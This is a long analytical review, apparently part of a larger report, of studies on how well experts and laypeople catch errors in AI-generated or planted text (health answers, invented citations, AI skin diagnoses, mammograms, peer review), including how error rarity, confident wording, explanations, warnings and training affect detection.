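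Six cases are not many. A court that caught 30% of such defects would still miss six in a row about 12% of the time. But the investigators also gave similar cases to 66 other law students, and those who worked without AI rejected 8 of the 11 seriously defective cases they saw (73%). They also rejected about 18% of the cases without such a defect, which gives

d′ = z(0.73) − z(0.18) = 0.61 − (−0.92) = 1.5

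The students had far less experience than the court's staff, but they had a checklist, 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. The court's attorneys average about four minutes per case. The court probably missed the defects because its staff lacked the time to find them, not the skill. But because serious defects were rare, about four in five of the students' rejections on these grounds were mistaken.

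When a filing misuses a case, the court record seldom shows whether the reader never opened the case or read it and misunderstood. An audit could easily separate the two by recording which cited cases each rater opens. More time would help a rater who accepts a false claim without opening the case, but one who reads the relevant page and still accepts the claim needs a better grasp of the law.

### Invented references in accepted papers

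Machine-learning conferences provide the opposite kind of evidence, a count of invented references that reviewers did not stop. NeurIPS is one of the field's leading conferences. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, ran their company's checking tool on 4,841 of the papers accepted for 2025 and reported at least 100 confirmed fakes. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, found that they were spread over 53 papers, or about 1.1% of those scanned, and that three to five experts had reviewed each paper. (The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* puts the number of papers at 51.)

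GPTZero sells the tool, so it has an interest in finding fakes, but others can look up the references. Some of the fakes were crude, with authors called "John Smith" and "Jane Doe". Others started from a real paper and added or dropped a co-author, or expanded an initial into a guessed first name, according to Fortune (2026). A reviewer who knew the real paper might miss such a change.

The NeurIPS board told Fortune that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, so they had at least some warning, but that is different from asking them to look up every reference. At three reviews per paper, these references got through at least 150 reviews, although some reviewers may have flagged one without effect.

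These numbers don't give a detection rate either, because nobody counted the fakes that reviewers did catch. The scan left out the roughly 16,000 papers that NeurIPS rejected, about three quarters of its submissions. Reviewers may have found invented references in some of those, or had authors remove them from papers that were later accepted. Authors may also have added a few fakes while revising after review. GPTZero had earlier found 50 invented references in papers still under review for another conference, ICLR 2026. Comparing a list like that with the reviews would give a detection rate, at least for the fakes the tool can find.

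The conferences have responded differently. The NeurIPS board said it was monitoring the use of language models. The organisers of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, chose to reject papers with hallucinated references without further review. ACL holds authors responsible for the accuracy of everything in their manuscripts. The organisers can check whether a reference exists without judging the science, so the policy doesn't depend on expert reviewers noticing fabricated citations. Someone would still have to read the cited paper to find out whether it supports the claim.

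## Do experts catch more than laypeople?

In MedHalu, the clearest comparison of the two groups, people with a health or medical degree caught more false health answers than people without one. Their lead was fairly large on short questions about illnesses and medicines, but small on long questions about personal circumstances. The reason for the lead is less clear, because the experts could look things up and nobody measured how much this helped them.

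### The same answers for both groups

Agarwal and colleagues hired 30 experts and 30 laypeople through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. All were native English speakers living in the UK. The researchers split a sample of 500 answers into ten batches of 50 and had three people from each group judge every batch. The raters had two hours to decide which answers contained a falsehood and to mark the false passages.

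The questions came from three collections. Medical experts wrote the HealthQA questions from articles on a health website, and a typical one is "What are the symptoms of tonsillitis?" MedicationQA contains short consumer questions about drugs. LiveQA contains questions that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine, with an average length of 42 words. In one, an airport worker who meets hundreds of people a day asks when it is safe to go back to work without exposing them to shingles.

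The table compares both groups with an imaginary rater who calls every answer false, assuming that about three quarters of the 500 answers were false, as in the full set. Balanced accuracy, which the paper calls macro-recall, is the average of the share of false answers that a rater flags and the share of sound answers that a rater passes.

| Questions | Rater | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
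|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | Experts | 81% | 0.79 | 84% |
| | Laypeople | 67% | 0.65 | 75% |
| | Always "false" | 75% | 0.43 | 50% |
| LiveQA | Experts | 59% | 0.57 | 58% |
| | Laypeople | 51% | 0.47 | 54% |
| | Always "false" | 71% | 0.42 | 50% |
| MedicationQA | Experts | 73% | 0.71 | 73% |
| | Laypeople | 58% | 0.57 | 61% |
| | Always "false" | 74% | 0.43 | 50% |

The paper's headline result is a macro-F1 of 0.70 for experts and 0.57 for laypeople. These scores are close to the unweighted averages of the three sets, in which LiveQA counts as much as HealthQA, although HealthQA is more than four times as large.

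### Someone who always says "false"

Overall, experts were barely more accurate than a hypothetical rater who never reads the answers. They scored six points higher than that rater on HealthQA, but one point lower on MedicationQA and twelve points lower on LiveQA. Laypeople scored lower than the hypothetical rater on all three. Weighted by dataset size, accuracy was about 76% for experts, 62% for laypeople and 74% for the hypothetical rater.

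This comparison is a little unfair to the human raters, who had no way of knowing that three quarters of the answers were false. The imaginary rater who calls everything false would be useless for choosing between answers. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, because it catches every false answer but passes no sound ones. Both groups did better than that on all three sets, although only slightly on LiveQA.

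One of the AI results in the same paper shows how badly accuracy can mislead. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, the experts' written reasons along with each answer, its accuracy on HealthQA was 81%, the same as the experts'. But its balanced accuracy was 63%, compared with 84% for the experts. The published figures imply that it flagged nearly every false answer and also about three quarters of the sound ones.

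The same arithmetic gives rough detection rates for people on HealthQA. Experts flagged about 78% of the false answers and 10% of the sound ones, and laypeople flagged about 59% and 9%. The d-prime was roughly 2 for experts and 1.6 for laypeople. Both groups flagged sound answers at about the same rate, so the experts' lead came almost entirely from catching more of the false ones. In a more typical set of 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, experts would miss about 11 at these rates and laypeople about 20.

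All of this depends on the mix of false and sound answers in the sample, and the MedicationQA figures suggest that the assumed mix may be wrong for that set. The experts' average precision there was 0.78, but with accuracy and balanced accuracy both at 73%, it could not have exceeded about 0.69 if three quarters of the answers were false. Either the sample contained a larger share of sound answers than the full set, or the investigators averaged the scores of raters who differed considerably. If about half of the sampled answers were sound, always saying "false" would be right only half the time, and the experts' 73% would look much better.

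The paper gives no confidence intervals. With thirty people in each group, the overall accuracy gap of about 14 points is unlikely to be due to chance, unless individuals within each group varied enormously. The gap on LiveQA could easily be due to chance, since only about 59 of the 500 answers would have come from that set.

### Who counted as an expert?

Of the 30 experts, 16 had a graduate degree in health or medicine and 14 had only an undergraduate one, the minimum requirement. Doctors in the UK qualify with an undergraduate degree, so those 14 may have included practising physicians. But someone who had studied public health and never treated a patient would also have met the requirement. The result therefore applies to people with some formal education in health, and experienced clinicians might have done better.

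The laypeople did surprisingly well on HealthQA. Their d-prime of 1.6 is close to that of the better doctor on the MEDEC notes, probably because many of the falsehoods were crude. The instructions to GPT-3.5 included an example of a false answer, which told a new mother to wait at least 24 hours before feeding her baby. Plenty of parents would object to that without medical training. Laypeople would presumably do much worse at spotting a plausible but wrong dose of a plausible drug, but experts would do worse too, so we can't tell whether the gap between them would grow.

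The experts told Agarwal and colleagues that they had reached their decisions by combining prior knowledge with looking things up on sites such as UpToDate, BMJ Best Practice, WebMD and the website of the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The first two are reference works for clinicians, but anyone can read the other two. The raters had an average of 2.4 minutes per answer, which is enough for a quick search. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how often the experts searched, or whether the laypeople did.

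Searching would have worked particularly well on these questions. The HealthQA questions came from a public website, and the correct answers to the MedicationQA questions came from sites such as MedlinePlus and the Mayo Clinic. Someone who typed the tonsillitis question into a search engine would find a reliable list of symptoms within seconds. The airport worker's question is harder to answer by searching, because the answer depends on details of the case.

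### How reliable are the labels?

MedHalu's labels record what the investigators told GPT-3.5 to write, but the model did not always produce a clear falsehood, as the reply about hydrogen peroxide showed. The instructions were also unclear in places. The investigators used the same example, about feeding a newborn, to illustrate both contradicting an established fact and straying from the question.

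Wrong labels lower everyone's scores, because any rater, good or careless, loses a point for passing an answer that is labelled false but contains nothing false. These errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so the true gap between experts and laypeople may be larger than the published one.

The experts' accuracy of about 76% corresponds to a kappa of just under 0.5, well below the 0.83 that the investigators report in support of the labels. Combining the verdicts of the three experts who judged each answer doesn't fully explain the difference. If each expert were right 76% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority verdict would be right about 86% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.65. The paper's ethics statement mentions six medical experts, while the rest of the paper mentions 30, so the 0.83 may come from a smaller, separate round of checking. Until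 someone explains the discrepancy, the accuracies are the safer guide because they come with a full set of related measures.

### Wrong diagnoses from an AI

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, is the largest recent study of laypeople and clinicians. It describes two experiments on diagnosing skin disease. In the first, 623 laypeople decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They also saw an AI's diagnosis of each photograph. The errors were the AI's own, but the investigators chose the photographs so that everyone saw exactly ten correct diagnoses and two wrong ones.

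Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the relevant part of the photograph, a few similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The investigators gave GPT-4V the diagnosis and told it to explain the reasoning, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
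|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The AI was right five times out of six, so it still raised laypeople's overall accuracy, from 69.7% to 75.8%. If they responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the written explanations would do more harm than good once it was right less than about 61% of the time. Most of the harm from a wrong diagnosis came from the diagnosis alone. After statistical adjustment, its effect was 4.8 points worse with a written explanation than without one (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3 points).

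In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice gave their top three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Wrong AI diagnoses changed their accuracy by about two points at most. The abstract of the published version, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, calls the physicians "resilient". In the MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

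The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the physicians' accuracy was already too low to fall much. They had to name the disease from a photograph, with no patient history, and their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. A wrong AI diagnosis could therefore lower their accuracy by about 11.5 points at most, even if every doctor copied it. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to another would show no change. Xu told Zewe that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, but in this experiment the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong.

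The physicians also made limited use of good advice. If they had copied the AI's diagnosis every time, they would have been right about 79% of the time. With its help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, and one of their three choices was right about 60% of the time. They may have been reluctant to adopt the AI's diagnosis as their first choice whether it was right or wrong, which would have protected them from its errors even if they didn't recognise any.

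Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two experiments are not directly comparable, because participants chose between two options in one and gave an open-ended diagnosis in the other. To compare people on the same task, they also gave the physicians' test to 320 medical students. They labelled people "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). People who knew more about skin disease were less likely to be deferential.

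The "deferential" label can cover both participants who trusted the AI and those who didn't know the right diagnosis. Each participant saw only two or three wrong AI diagnoses. A doctor who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a 74% chance of getting all of those cases wrong, and could then be labelled deferential. The students may have trusted the AI more, as medical students misled by AI explanations seem to have done in the trial by Teng and colleagues. They may also just have known fewer skin diseases.

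Columbia DBMI's point that clinicians defer more when they see the AI's answer first also comes from this study. The increase was 19 percentage points among physicians who got written explanations, but in their supplementary analysis, Xu and colleagues found that the order had no statistically significant effect on deference among physicians.

### Trusting advice and finding errors in it

Two other studies often come up as evidence that laypeople can't spot AI errors. Neither measured whether they could.

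Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, ran three experiments with a total of 300 laypeople. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online medical forum, and had an AI model answer the same questions. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, identifies the model as GPT-3. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. Laypeople who didn't know the source rated the answers' trustworthiness on a five-point scale, giving the accurate AI answers an average of 4.26, the inaccurate ones 4.06, and the doctors' replies 3.85.

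How much laypeople trusted inaccurate answers is worrying, but nobody asked them to look for errors, and there was no record of which statements were wrong. An answer could count as inaccurate if three of the physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it accurate, so some of these answers may have contained no definite falsehood. The doctors' replies were also hastily written. One, on taping fingers to prevent football injuries, is full of typing errors, and Hedrih notes that doctors on such forums volunteer their time and may not give their best answers. Low marks for those replies could reflect poor writing as much as poor medical advice.

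The laypeople also guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. This didn't test whether they could spot a false answer, since someone can know a claim is false without knowing who wrote it.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference in law. In the study, laypeople in the UK read 18 legal problems, with advice from either ChatGPT-4o or a lawyer. On a nine-point scale of willingness to act on the advice, people who did not know its source rated the AI's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment found a smaller gap (7.08 and 6.82). When people knew who had written the advice, the difference nearly disappeared.

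In a third experiment, laypeople distinguished the AI's advice from the lawyers' at a rate better than chance. But the investigators did not plant errors in the advice, mark it for accuracy or ask any lawyers to rate it, so the experiments can't show how many errors laypeople missed or whether lawyers would have caught more. Participants in the first experiment spent a median of about 15 minutes on the whole task, or less than a minute per problem, so they can't have checked the advice much.

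### Knowing the answer or knowing what to check

One of these legal problems illustrates two advantages an expert may have. A man's father received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted the name and explained what that section prohibits, but the lawyer assumed the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers something else.

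A traffic lawyer who read ChatGPT's advice might spot the problem at once because she knows the names of the relevant laws. A lawyer from another field might not, but could still catch it if she routinely looked up every statute before relying on it. Laypeople can't easily acquire the traffic lawyer's knowledge, but they could learn to look up statutes.

MedHalu supports an expert advantage but doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of searching, since the experts said they used both their knowledge and reference sites. Their lead was smallest on LiveQA, where the questions were hardest to look up. We would expect this if searching accounted for much of the lead, but the set is small and doubtful labels could produce the same pattern. The skin-disease experiments offer some evidence that knowledge helps, because people who knew more about skin disease were less likely to be deferential,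 but the measure is too crude to rely on. Better evidence that experts know what to check comes from mathematicians, who look back and forth between the lines of a proof more than students do.

Agarwal and colleagues may already have data that would help show whether experts catch more errors just because they read more carefully. Some of the study's false answers contradict themselves, which a careful layperson could notice without knowing any medicine, while others contradict medical facts. If experts did better than laypeople only on the second kind, careful reading would be an unlikely explanation. The paper reports the AI models' results separately for each kind, but not the people's.

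Even that breakdown would not separate what the experts knew from what they looked up. To do that, investigators would need to let half of each group search the internet, block the other half, and record which pages people opened. If laypeople with access to the NHS website did nearly as well as the experts, it might be cheaper to have them check everyday health answers, even after paying them for the extra time.

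## What makes a planted error easier or harder to catch?

Experts miss more errors when errors are rare. In the best study of this effect, radiologists missed 30% of cancers when cancers were rare, up from 12% when they were more common. Peer reviewers also report fewer errors in papers with positive results, and in the best study of that effect, they found half as many planted errors in those papers. Both effects are large enough to change what an audit score means. Training reviewers made a much smaller difference, about half an error out of nine. The evidence on confident wording, explanations and warnings is thinner, and some of it doesn't measure detection directly.

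Only an experiment that changes one condition and keeps the rest as similar as possible can isolate effects like these.

### Rare errors

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a visual target. Participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared a tenth of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

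People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner. They also become less willing to flag doubtful cases, which is often sensible. Suppose a rater with a d-prime of 1.7, like the better doctor on the MEDEC notes, wants to minimize misses and false alarms combined. If half the texts are faulty, the best threshold catches 80% of the faulty ones and flags 20% of the sound ones. If only 5% are faulty, the same threshold produces about 198 mistakes in 1,000 texts, 188 of them false alarms. A much higher threshold cuts the total to about 45, but the rater then catches only 19% of the faulty texts.

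Real raters don't work out their threshold with a formula, but the example shows how far detection can fall without any loss of skill.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to professionals at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with a visible cancer and 50 without, into the routine screening work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising a test case. Nine months after this ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

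| | Routine screening (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Sound mammograms flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d-prime | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in routine screening were visible. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

If the radiologists had changed only their threshold, d-prime would have stayed at 1.8, and reducing false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses to about 17%. The actual miss rate was 30%, so they may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic. But only one radiologist read each test case there, and chance could easily have produced the difference in d-prime.

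The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the clinic sends a healthy woman for more tests, while one in the laboratory has no such consequence, which gives raters there a reason to flag more cases even if cancer is equally common. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher with apparently real patients. Stronger evidence for the role of prevalence comes from laboratory experiments that have repeatedly found the same pattern without changing the setting. The estimate of the effect's size among professionals at work still comes mainly from this one study.

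Many audits plant an error in about half the texts, so they probably overstate the share of errors that raters catch in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. If rarity reduced detection in text as much as it does in mammograms, a rater who caught 88% of the errors in an audit would catch about 70% in ordinary work. But reading differs from searching an image for a faint shape, and there seems to be no equivalent experiment with written answers.

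D-prime may carry over from audits to ordinary work better than the detection rate does. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence changed readers' confidence ratings but not how well they separated diseased from healthy cases. Calculating d-prime requires the false alarm rate, which is another reason for auditors to publish it.

An auditor could also copy the first half of the mammogram study and plant a few errors in texts that people are already checking. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely plant cases this way to assess their radiologists. But the planted cases have to stay rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an attempt to improve detection by adding many fake targets to a simulated screening task. In its second experiment, people found more targets, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about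 20%, and they got no better at telling targets from non-targets.

### Conclusions that reviewers like

Seth Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon, and his colleagues wrote two versions of a paper on a fictitious trial of antibiotics to prevent infection after surgery. One treatment worked better in the first version, while the second showed no clear difference. The versions were otherwise identical, including their five planted errors, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. The team sent one of the versions to each of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. The reviewers knew they might receive a test paper at some point in the year, but not which paper it was.

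The 210 reviewers who replied found few of the five planted errors, averaging 0.41 (8%) in the positive version and 0.85 (17%) in the other. Reviewers of the positive version also rated the methods section higher (8.24 against 7.53), although it was identical in both versions, and a larger share of them recommended publication (97% against 80%).

Reviewers who want a paper published have less reason to list its faults, so some may have noticed errors and not mentioned them. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If those who recommended publication listed 0.41 errors whichever version they read, the 20% who did not recommend the no-difference version would have had to list about 2.6 of the five errors each to bring that version's average up to 0.85. That is possible, but it would make them far better at catching errors than everyone else.

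The experiment was large and randomised, and the effect is big enough to matter. But surgeons were still debating which antibiotic regimen to use, so the experiment shows a preference for positive results, not for results the reviewers already believed.

The evidence usually cited for the effect of belief is much weaker. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent versions of a fictitious paper to 75 reviewers associated with a journal of behaviourist psychology. The paper examined whether children lose interest in an activity after the rewards for it stop, an idea that behaviourists strongly rejected. Some reviewers read results that supported the behaviourist view, and others read results that contradicted it.

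The error in Mahoney's paper was accidental. The text described dividing eight children into three equal groups, which is impossible, while a table gave data for 12. Among reviewers who read results that fit their views, 25% pointed out the contradiction, compared with 71% of those who read results that did not. The percentages and the total of 67 reviews imply counts of 3 out of 12 and 10 out of 14. If one more reviewer in the first group had noticed the mistake, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

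Two other groups read ambiguous results with a discussion that either supported or opposed behaviourism. When the discussion supported it, 54% noticed the contradiction, compared with 29% when it opposed it. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people checked unwelcome claims more carefully. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it still makes the more famous difference less convincing.

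Raters' beliefs could still plausibly affect whether they catch an error. The programmers who judged explanations in FindTheFlaws often missed subtle errors when the explanation reached the correct conclusion. But Mahoney's accidental typo is too little evidence to estimate the size of the effect.

### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether people see fewer errors in answers that sound confident. The raters were crowdworkers, not experts, and had to be native English speakers with a perfect approval record on earlier tasks. The answers came from models that are now old, such as Llama 2 13B.

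The investigators gave the models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. Because the errors occurred naturally rather than being planted, the investigators also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves, though they admit their checks were not strictly an unbiased standard. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the investigators did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones.

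According to the investigators, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers written in the models' normal style, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers, however, thought they contained more. Tone therefore seems to have affected the crowdworkers' judgement, but it may not have affected their ability to find errors. The investigators compared overall error rates, so crowdworkers could have raised their count for cautious answers by objecting more readily to sound statements, without getting better at telling them from errors.

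A later study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), offers only indirect support because it did not vary wording by itself. It found that AI models expressed more conviction and hedged less than human persuaders. People also became less likely to follow deceptive models as they answered more questions, so the advantage of a confident style may wear off.

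A little evidence suggests that the form of a text affects experts too. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about an experiment in which Scandinavian reviewers read a paper in either English or their own language. They missed planted errors more often in the English version and rated it as stronger. The English may have impressed them, or they may have found mistakes harder to see in a second language.

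For now, an auditor planting an error should keep the tone of the original text. If the planted sentence sounds more certain than the original, nobody will know whether raters missed the error because it was hard to spot or because of the wording.

### Why explanations helped in one trial and hurt in another

Two trials published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 seem to have conflicting results on AI explanations. In the trial by Teng and colleagues, misleading explanations harmed medical students' performance and correct ones did not help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report that step-by-step explanations helped radiologists correct an AI's mistakes.

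The 111 students had finished their foundational courses but not started their main hospital training. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group received no explanations, one received correct AI explanations, and one received explanations that the investigators had deliberately made plausible but wrong. *Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial, gives enough figures to calculate how often each group chose the wrong answer that the misleading explanations promoted.

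| Explanation | Chose the right answer | Chose the promoted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 20% |
| Correct | 23% | 23% |
| Misleading | 9% | 64% |

If the questions had five options each, students without help did about as well as guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. If 64% of the misled group's answers followed the explanation and the other 36% were spread evenly over the remaining four options, that group would be right 9% of the time, which is what happened. The explanations may have replaced guesses rather than overridden anything the students knew, in which case ignorance could account for most of these errors.

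Oddly, the correct explanations didn't help. Students given misleading explanations chose the wrong answer those explanations supported 64% of the time, but students given correct explanations chose the right answer only 23% of the time. Perhaps the correct explanations gave medical background without pointing clearly to one option. Without knowing whether they did, we can't infer that misleading explanations are generally more influential than correct ones. Both kinds raised students' confidence from 1.4 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale.

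Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to each diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, with GPT-4's own errors left in.

| Format of the advice | AI's diagnosis was right | Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong | Accuracy compared with no AI |
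|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25% to 31% | +5.0 points |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 63% to 80% | +2.5 points |

Step-by-step explanations improved accuracy the most, but the middle column does not show that they helped radiologists catch errors. Radiologists who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. The explanations seem to protect against errors only when compared with the lists, and the three formats did not produce errors on all the same cases.

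The extra accuracy must therefore have come mostly from the cases where the AI was right. GPT-4 solved one more case out of 20 with step-by-step reasoning than with a diagnosis alone, and the radiologists accepted its correct diagnoses somewhat more readily. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI was right. But when Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases that the AI got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. That comparison left out many cases, including those where the format had made the most difference.

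The two trials therefore conflict less than they seem to. The misled students in the first trial saw only wrong explanations, while in the second, four in five of the diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning were correct. A person who believed every explanation would do badly in the first trial and well in the second.

The misled students still followed wrong advice more often (64%) than the radiologists with step-by-step explanations (30%). Expertise is probably the main reason, since the radiologists could compare the AI's reasoning with what they knew. But the explanations shown to the students were also written to deceive, and the students could choose the wrong answer from a list, while the radiologists had to type a diagnosis.

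Neither trial shows that a wrong answer is harder to catch when it comes with an explanation, because Teng and colleagues had no group that saw the wrong answer alone. Xu and colleagues did compare the two, with laypeople judging moles, and found that a written explanation added about five percentage points to the harm from wrong answers. That effect comes from only one experiment, and it matters less than whether the advice is right or whether the reader knows the subject.

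### Warnings and traffic lights

The trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a much more specific warning than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. In it, 72 doctors trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors were assigned to also see ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three AI models from different families supplied the ratings, which the investigators averaged.

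The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though this score does not measure how often they caught the errors. If the signals made no difference to the three sound cases, the gain on the three faulty ones would be about 15 points. Both groups had the same faulty advice, so this comparison is cleaner than the one in the earlier trial with 44 physicians, where the control group had sound advice on every case.

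The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light probably had the larger effect, because it showed doctors which recommendations to distrust. It is therefore closer to a second opinion than a warning, and it works only if the other models don't make the same mistake. They are unlikely to repeat an error that a person inserted by hand, but they may well make one that ChatGPT made naturally, and the doctor would then see a reassuring green light.

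Less specific interventions have had mixed results. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians judged how far to trust an AI's list of possible diagnoses, but this did not improve their diagnostic accuracy. They overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and the procedure gave them no feedback about this.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* concludes that warning people makes them less likely to pick up an AI's bias. In the study, 175 university students classified fictitious tissue samples after being told that an AI was "20% wrong", that it was "80% correct", or nothing about its accuracy. Their average age was 18 and the disease was invented, so the result is weak evidence about experts, who can check the AI against their own knowledge. A case-by-case signal looks promising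 for doctors, but the evidence is one trial with a wide confidence interval, which is not enough to rely on.

### Training reviewers

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten randomised trials, but its finding that training slightly improves error detection comes from only one, the BMJ trial. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of the nine major errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as low.

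How long the benefit of training lasts is less clear than summaries of the trial suggest. ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes open peer review, reports that the benefit was no longer apparent six months after training. But Cochrane's figure of 2.7 errors found by untrained reviewers matches their score on the third paper, which they reviewed about six months later. They had found only 2.13 errors in the second paper, which they reviewed soon after the other reviewers were trained.

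If Cochrane did use the third paper, the benefit of training had shrunk but not disappeared. Assuming that about a third of the reviewers were untrained, the trained ones would have found about 3.0 errors on average in the second paper, roughly 0.9 more than the untrained ones. Six months later the difference was 0.55. The original investigators compared the workshop and the self-teaching package separately with no training, while Cochrane appears to have combined the two trained groups, which makes a small difference easier to detect.

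Many reviewers also dropped out, with 609 at the start and only 418 in the analysis. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, rate the trial at high risk of bias for this reason. If less diligent reviewers were more likely to leave the trained groups, their absence would account for some of the apparent benefit of training. Even if training produced all of the benefit, the trained reviewers still missed nearly six of the nine major errors.

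## Does catching planted errors predict catching natural ones?

Raters who catch more planted errors probably catch more natural ones too, but their catch rate for planted errors is a poor estimate of their catch rate for natural ones. The best direct evidence is that peer reviewers who found more of the flaws in a test manuscript also tended to get better marks from editors for their ordinary reviews. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored the same experts on both kinds of error.

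### The same rate or the same ranking

Transfer from planted to natural errors can mean that raters catch the same share of both, or that the raters who do best on planted errors also do best on natural ones. Either can be true without the other, as three hypothetical raters illustrate.

| | Planted errors caught | Natural errors caught, if only the ranking transfers | Natural errors caught, if only the average rate transfers |
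|---|---|---|---|
| Rater C | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Rater D | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Rater E | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 60% |

The audit could rank the raters correctly, with C as the best, and still make the group look twice as good at catching natural errors as it is. It could also get the group's average right but rank the raters wrongly, so that a hospital that hired the top scorer would get the worst checker in the group. That could happen if the planted errors were mostly slips that a good proofreader notices, while the natural ones were mostly mistakes about medicine.

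A hospital choosing someone to check its chatbot's answers only needs to know how the candidates rank, but a regulator estimating how many wrong doses reach patients needs to know what share of errors the checkers catch.

### Estimating how many errors are left

By the 1970s, software engineers were trying to use planted errors to estimate how many real ones they had missed. According to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a technical report for the US Air Force, Harlan Mills first suggested planting known bugs in a program for this purpose. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by tagging and releasing some fish and then checking what share of the next catch has tags.

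Suppose an auditor plants 20 errors in a long document. A rater finds 12 of them, along with 9 natural errors. The rater has caught 60% of the planted errors, and if the rate is the same for natural ones, then

natural errors = 9 × (20 ÷ 12) = 15

so the rater missed 6. All of this depends on natural errors being exactly as easy to find as planted ones. If they are half as easy, the rater caught only 30% of them, and the document contained 30.

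| Natural errors compared with planted ones | Share of natural errors caught | Natural errors in the document | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat easier | 75% | 12 | 3 |
| Equally easy | 60% | 15 | 6 |
| Half as easy | 30% | 30 | 21 |

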